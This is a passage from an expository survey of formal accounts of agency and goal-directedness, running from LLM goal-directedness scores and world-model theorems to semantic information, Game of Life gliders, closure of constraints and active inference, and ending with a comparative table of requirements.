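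A low score may also reflect a lack of ability, so *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a system's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means it did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance. For example, a program that measures blocks badly may not build the tallest possible tower, but it can still score 1 if it builds the tallest one its abilities allow. The tester has to estimate those abilities separately. The tester also chooses the task, so the score measures how fully the program pursues a goal that someone gave it.

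Other researchers want to look inside the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because the behaviour then becomes the definition of agency. It proposes a necessary but not sufficient condition for agency, based on how a system processes information. López-Díaz and Gershenson ask biologists to measure whether a system maintains its own constraints and whether an anticipatory structure it produced changes how it interacts with its surroundings.

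### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure?

If behaving like an agent required a certain kind of internal structure, we could use a behavioural test to detect that structure. The *Agent structure problem* is to find out when agent-like behaviour does require it. Scott Garrabrant wrote about the idea in 2019, and John Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it. The idea is still a "pre-formal conjecture" because no one has settled exactly what "agent-like" should mean. One proposal is that an agent has a model of the world, a representation of what it values and a process that uses both to choose actions.

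The difference matters for prediction. *Behavior versus structure* points out that a system that behaves like an agent in the situations we have tested may not do so in new ones, whereas a system with the structure of an agent will.

An enormous look-up table, like the one for the Tower of Hanoi, is the obvious counterexample to the conjecture. But the number of rows doubles with each yes-or-no observation, so a table that covers every sequence of 20 observations needs 2²⁰ rows, or about a million. Considering only systems with short descriptions excludes most tables and makes the conjecture more plausible.

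A weaker version of the conjecture allows the agent-like structure to be somewhere in the system's history. Someone who found a lookup table that plays chess well would reasonably suspect that a chess player or a planning program had filled it in. This resembles what Kenton and colleagues say about thermostats and their designers.

Recent theorems address part of the problem. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can pursue many different goals on request, including goals with several steps, we can work out how its environment behaves from its choices alone.

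Suppose that pushing a door opens it 70% of the time, and that an agent has learned this. The agent must go left or right and then push the door 100 times. Going left succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and going right succeeds if it opens more than k times. A competent agent will go right when k is small and left when k is large. It will switch when k is about 70, so we can infer the probability that the door opens from the switching point.

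If the true probability of an event is P, the error in the probability we recover is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest proportion by which its chance of success may fall short of the best possible. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n = 101 and at most about 0.02 when n = 1,001. Richens and colleagues prove that, for goals that concern only the next moment, these probabilities cannot be usefully estimated from even an optimal agent's choices.

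The word "contain" in the title is a little misleading. The method uses only the agent's choices, so it would recover the same model from a look-up table that covered every goal. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains information about the world, but not that the agent consults a separate internal model.

The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes both assumptions, although the model we can recover from a random agent is less accurate. It also extends the result to agents that can pursue a smaller range of goals.

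In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a result about memory that comes closer to a claim about structure. Suppose an animal keeps arriving at the same fork. After some journeys there is a 90% chance of food on the left, and after others a 90% chance on the right, but the fork always looks the same. If both kinds of journey are equally common, an animal that remembers nothing will find food half the time, whatever it does. An animal that remembers its journey can find food 90% of the time, so the animal without memory does about 44% worse (1 − 0.5/0.9). An animal that finds food much more than half the time must have something inside it that differs after the two kinds of journey.

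Nayebi emphasises that a task requires only the distinctions it tests. A bacterium illustrates this, although we can't ask it to pursue a different goal. It may encounter the same sugar concentration when the level is rising or falling, and it must tell which to adjust its tumbling. It therefore needs a memory such as the one its methyl groups provide. It does not need to represent where the sugar is, because it can move towards sugar without knowing its location.

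## What must a model contain for the goals to be the system's own?

A bacterium that can no longer detect whether sugar is increasing may starve, whereas a thermostat with a failed sensor will last just as long, even if the room gets too cold. We could therefore treat survival as a system's goal and ask what information it needs to survive, instead of choosing a goal for it.

### Information that a system needs

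Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turn this idea into a measure that applies to any physical system, living or not. They call any correlation between a system and its surroundings "syntactic" information, and the part of it that the system needs to continue existing "semantic", or meaningful, information. Unlike the etiological account of function, their definition doesn't depend on the system's history.

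They measure how far a system still exists by its viability:

V = −S, where S = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at some later time. S is the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many states. When a bacterium dies and falls apart, its atoms could be in far more arrangements than before, so S rises and V falls. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that about one in 2 to the power of 46 million possible arrangements of the atoms in *E. coli* is a living cell. A system with high entropy is therefore very unlikely to be in one of the few arrangements that count as alive.

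To find out whether information matters, they imagine an experiment that keeps the same systems and the same surroundings but shuffles which system is in which surroundings. In symbols, this replaces the joint probability p(x, y) with p(x)p(y). If viability then falls, the system needed at least some of the information it had. They give three examples:

- *Rocks.* If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble in the next year.
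- *Hurricanes.* If we move a hurricane to another stretch of warm sea under cool air, it will be in much the same condition an hour later.
- *Birds that store food.* If we move such a bird to a random part of the forest, it can't find the food it has hidden and is more likely to die within a year.

Only the bird has much meaningful information. By the same test, a thermostat has very little, because swapping thermostats between rooms would not make them wear out sooner.

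### An animal that knows where its food is

Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulate an agent, which we can think of as an animal, in a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them. The animal starts in the middle, at place 3, and moves towards where it believes the food is. It eats as soon as it is within one place of the food. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a high-entropy state that represents death.

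An animal that knows where the food is always eats. After complete scrambling, it heads for a random place instead. If the food is at 2, 3 or 4, which happens 60% of the time, the animal still eats immediately. If the food is at 1 or 5, the animal gets it only by heading to the correct side, as it will for two of the five places it might choose. Its chance of eating is therefore

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76

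The animal misses the food 24% of the time, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculate that its viability falls by about 22.1 bits.

Some of what the animal knew was useless to it. Knowing which of five places contains the food amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But the animal could confuse places 2, 3 and 4 without any harm. It needs to know only whether the food is at 1, at 5 or somewhere in between, which amounts to

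0.6 log₂(1/0.6) + 2 × 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 1.37 bits

So about 59% of its information is meaningful.

In a variation, the agent uses what it knows to move away from the food. Scrambling that information then makes the agent more viable, so the information has negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret this as a way for a system to misrepresent the world. Their measure therefore allows for a kind of mistake, which attractors alone do not.

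### Does this assume that persistence is a goal?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. The scientist also chooses the boundary of the system, the time scale and the starting probabilities. They suggest searching for the boundaries and time scales at which information is most valuable, which might pick out agents automatically, but they leave this for future work.

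They argue that viability is still less arbitrary than a goal such as making money, because we can define it for any physical system and a system nearly always has to exist to achieve anything else. That is a good reason to expect agents to protect themselves, but something can be necessary for almost every goal without being a goal itself. For example, climbers need a rope on most routes, but having a rope is not why they climb.

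Low entropy is also an imperfect sign that a system still exists. Freezing a bacterium lowers its entropy even if the cell dies. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a system could remain viable by this measure while turning into something else.

Some animals also act in ways that shorten their lives. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because its barbed sting stays in the skin. Knowing where the intruder is makes the bee less likely to survive, so measured by survival, the bee is misusing what it knows. If we treat the whole colony as the system instead, the same information may be valuable.

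Taking persistence as the norm therefore assumes, without argument, that a system has a norm of its own. It is a more reasonable starting point if we have another reason, such as closure of constraints, to think the system has one. We can then use the measure to find which information serves that norm.

### A glider and its limits

In a simple artificial world, we can try to work out a system's boundary and its conditions for survival from its own processes. One such world is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step.

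A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that re-forms one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The cells don't move, so the glider persists only because each pattern produces the next. Gliders can form without anyone placing them on the grid, and Beer, in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, studies how they form, persist and disappear after a random start.

In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul describe the glider as a network of processes. Each process turns a cell on, turns it off or keeps it as it is, and the result helps determine which processes can happen next. They find 352 processes with 5,912 links between them. Of the processes, 32 produce only "waste" that the glider leaves behind, and the other 320 form a closed network.

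From this network, they work out which surroundings a glider can survive. They consider the glider together with two layers of cells around it, 78 cells in all. The second layer matters because it affects the first, and the glider is about to move into part of the first. The 2⁷⁸ possible arrangements fall into three groups:

| Arrangement of the 78 cells | Number |
|---|---|
| A glider in the centre that survives the next step | 1.83 × 10¹⁴ |
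| A glider in the centre that does not survive | 1.44 × 10¹⁷ |
| No glider in the centre | 3.02 × 10²³ |

A glider survives in only about one in 786 of the arrangements that contain one. This figure makes it look more fragile than it usually is, because the count includes every way of filling the cells around it. On an infinite, otherwise empty grid, a glider would continue for ever.

The glider's limit follows from its organisation and the rules of the grid, whereas Ashby wired the 45-degree limit into his homeostat. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* maps the glider's response to every disturbance that does not destroy it. These disturbances fall into six classes according to how they change the glider, so in a very limited sense it can distinguish six kinds of surroundings. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) generalises this approach to systems that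 change partly at random.

However, the glider cannot detect its own limit. It responds only to the first layer of cells, but whether it is about to disintegrate depends partly on the second. An agent might not need to detect such a limit if it can detect something closely related, as a bacterium detects sugar rather than starvation. But the glider does nothing to avoid danger. A disturbance may change its direction, whether or not the new one is safer.

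Beer and colleagues concede that even this limit depends partly on an observer. They count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation, but we could count it as surviving if it re-forms immediately. A block, which is a square of four "on" cells, shows the difference. Each cell has three "on" neighbours, so all four stay on. If we turn one off, it still has three "on" neighbours, so it turns on again at the next step. We could say that a new block replaced the one we destroyed, as the strict rule implies, or that the same block repaired itself, as the lenient rule allows.

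*Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that the block, a pattern that never changes if left alone, meets both of Maturana and Varela's conditions for autopoiesis, or self-production. The paper assumes, without formal proof, that every pattern that stays still, oscillates or travels also meets them. If so, almost anything that lasts in the Game of Life produces itself, and self-production would do little to distinguish agents from other stable patterns there.

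### Systems that make their own machinery

The rules of the Game of Life keep working whatever happens to a glider, but a living cell has to make the machinery that carries out its processes. López-Díaz and Gershenson base their theory of agency on this difference. They start from a model by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr in which a cell fabricates its parts and assembles them into working machinery, which then fabricates more parts. They add to this model processes for sensing the surroundings and responding to them.

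López-Díaz and Gershenson also give each process its own time scale, since a cell has to replace each enzyme before it wears out. A diagram of which parts make which others leaves out these time scales, so they unfold it in time, as a network in which the probable state of each part depends on the earlier states of others. They emphasise that this network, including any Markov blankets in it, only describes a system whose closure we have already established.

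By removing relations from the full model, they work out what each one contributes. Without sensing and response, for example, a system can still make itself but cannot adjust how it interacts with its surroundings. They distinguish four conditions:

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Makes and maintains the constraints it needs, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings | A flame or a convection cell |
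| Goal-directedness | Tends towards states that keep it viable | A ball settling in a bowl, or a machine whose goal comes from its designer |
| Agency | Adjusts its interactions in the light of possible futures, using an internal structure that it maintains | A thermostat, which corrects a quantity that its designer chose |
| Open-endedness | Changes what it can sense, what it can do or what counts as viable | A program that only adjusts its parameters |

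López-Díaz and Gershenson deny that these are successive stages of evolution, because systems can have some of the relevant features without others. For example, chemists have made polymer vesicles that grow and reproduce but do not make machinery for interpreting signals.

One proposed measure is the share of the parts connecting signals to responses that a system maintains for itself, weighted by how much each part matters for viability. A thermostat scores 0 because its sensor and switch both came from a factory. If we consider only the receptors and the enzyme CheA in *E. coli*, the cell scores 1 because it makes both.

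They test for anticipation in two steps. First, an experimenter checks whether some internal variable improves predictions of the system's future viability. Then the experimenter disrupts that variable to see whether the system becomes worse at keeping itself viable. They suggest studying the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell that coordinates its movements partly through internal calcium oscillations. If the oscillations help it anticipate, disrupting them should impair its behaviour even when the cues around it remain.

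*E. coli* might pass this test for the wrong reason. Its methyl groups would help us predict whether it will reach food, and disrupting them would stop it from climbing the sugar gradient, but they record only the past. A more general version of the test also gives the experimenter the system's history. The methyl groups would then add little to the prediction, because past sugar concentrations largely determine them. *E. coli* might therefore pass the first version but fail the more general one.

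### Can the list of variables change?

A mathematical model usually starts with a fixed list of variables and a rule for how they change. In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argue that an organism's development and interaction with the world can change the relevant variables, the constraints on them and even the laws that govern them. They are criticising versions of the free energy principle that assume a steady state. When a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, for instance, the angle of its wings begins to affect where it goes. A model of the caterpillar would probably not have included that variable.

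They also distinguish a system's structure from its organisation. Its structure consists of its actual parts and their relations, while its organisation is the more abstract set of relations that makes it the kind of system it is. A dog's structure changes as it grows, but it remains a living organism. Showing that some of a system's variables stay within a certain range does not show that the system maintains its organisation. A crystal, for example, keeps its form for a long time but does not regenerate the processes that produced it.

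A modeller could reply by including wing angle from the start, with a special value for "no wings". This works in hindsight, but doing it in advance would require knowing everything that might ever matter to the animal. Di Paolo and colleagues do not claim to have proved that such a model is impossible.

No law of physics has to change during metamorphosis either, so the objection must concern the variables we use to describe the organism as a whole. The variables relevant to a system can change even when its state space and underlying rules are fixed. The glider's grid and rules stay the same, but Beer and colleagues found that the cells relevant to its survival differ from one step to the next and include some outside it. We would miss this if we recorded only the glider's position and direction.

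López-Díaz and Gershenson try to allow for three kinds of change. A system can update the probabilities in its network, as when an animal learns that a familiar smell is a less reliable sign of food. It can change which variables affect one another, as when the animal begins to use the smell to avoid predators. It can also acquire new variables, as when the animal's lineage evolves a new sense organ. Only new variables or new roles for variables would make a system open-ended, and they leave the strongest version of this claim for future work.

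### A control centre that needs electricity

In *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) argues that being good at keeping something stable does not give a system goals of its own. Her main example is the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which forecasts demand and adjusts supply to keep the power lines at 400 kilovolts. The centre depends on its own success, because it runs on electricity and its backup generators could not power it indefinitely. But its wires and chips would survive a blackout, and it could resume work as before when the power returned.

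The control centre therefore needs its own activity to keep working, whereas a bacterium needs its metabolism to keep existing, because it would fall apart otherwise. Nave concludes that only systems with closure of constraints, which must keep finding energy to rebuild themselves, have their own existence as a goal.

Frozen bacteria complicate this contrast. Laboratories store *E. coli* in freezers for years with almost no metabolism, yet many of the cells grow again after thawing. Nave could reply that freezing also slows the decay that metabolism normally repairs. But like Weber and Varela, she still has to explain why a system should have a purpose because it depends on its own activity. Nave accepts that her argument will probably not convince someone determined to reduce subjectivity to atoms. Still, it does explain why the 400-kilovolt target belongs to the people who use the grid,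 since the centre's structure would survive if nobody met the target.

### A reply from active inference

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, defend using active inference to model agents with their own goals. They accept that pendulums and Watt governors also fit the mathematics, and call such cases "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, a system selects actions according to the free energy it expects in the future, so it can actively change its relation to its surroundings. They describe a simulation in which an artificial bacterium learned chemotaxis this way.

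Kiverstein and colleagues answer the objection about history by pointing to metastable systems, which repeatedly approach certain patterns without ever settling into one. The past can keep affecting such a system because it has no single steady state that it reaches regardless of its history. They think adaptive active inference can model these systems, but said in 2022 that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet done so.

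Metastability would help with the problem of a system forgetting its history. It does not explain how a system could acquire new variables, because a metastable system can move among a fixed set of states indefinitely. Choosing actions by expected free energy also requires preferences, and Kiverstein and colleagues accept that the free energy principle cannot supply an agent's values by itself. They look to the enactive approach to explain where values come from, and to active inference to model them mathematically.

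### Seven requirements

None of the models discussed so far clearly meets every requirement in the table below. Models that base a norm on a system's own survival do not require the system to represent an outcome. Friston and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi program does represent an outcome, but the programmers chose that outcome.

| Requirement | Which models meet it? | Which fall short? | Is it disputed? |
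|---|---|---|---|
| A boundary that comes from the system's own processes | Beer and colleagues; Montévil and Mossio; López-Díaz and Gershenson | Kolchinsky and Wolpert, because the scientist draws it | Yes. An observer may still have to choose which processes to include |
| Action distinct from passive change | Barandiaran and colleagues, in part; López-Díaz and Gershenson, through sensing and response | The glider, which does not regulate its interactions | Most accept the need for it, but not a single definition |
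| A norm that the system can violate | Kolchinsky and Wolpert and López-Díaz and Gershenson, if survival is a norm | Accounts that define a goal as an attractor | Yes. Survival may be only a result, not a norm |
| Sensitivity to the consequences of action | Kenton and colleagues; López-Díaz and Gershenson, through anticipation | The glider | Yes. In simple organisms, evolution may have done the adapting |
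| Represented outcomes, for intention | Friston and colleagues' planning program | The glider; Kolchinsky and Wolpert, who set representation aside | Yes. Some philosophers deny that intention is a mental state, and many accounts of agency do not require it |
| A bar on trivial attributions | Orseau and colleagues; Kolchinsky and Wolpert, who exclude rocks and hurricanes | McGregor and colleagues' teleo-environments; autopoiesis in the Game of Life, which includes blocks | Most accept the need for it, but not where to set it |
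| Change in the system's own organisation | López-Díaz and Gershenson, in outline only | Active inference with a fixed set of states | Yes. Di Paolo and colleagues connect it with agency itself, but López-Díaz and Gershenson require its strongest form only for open-endedness |
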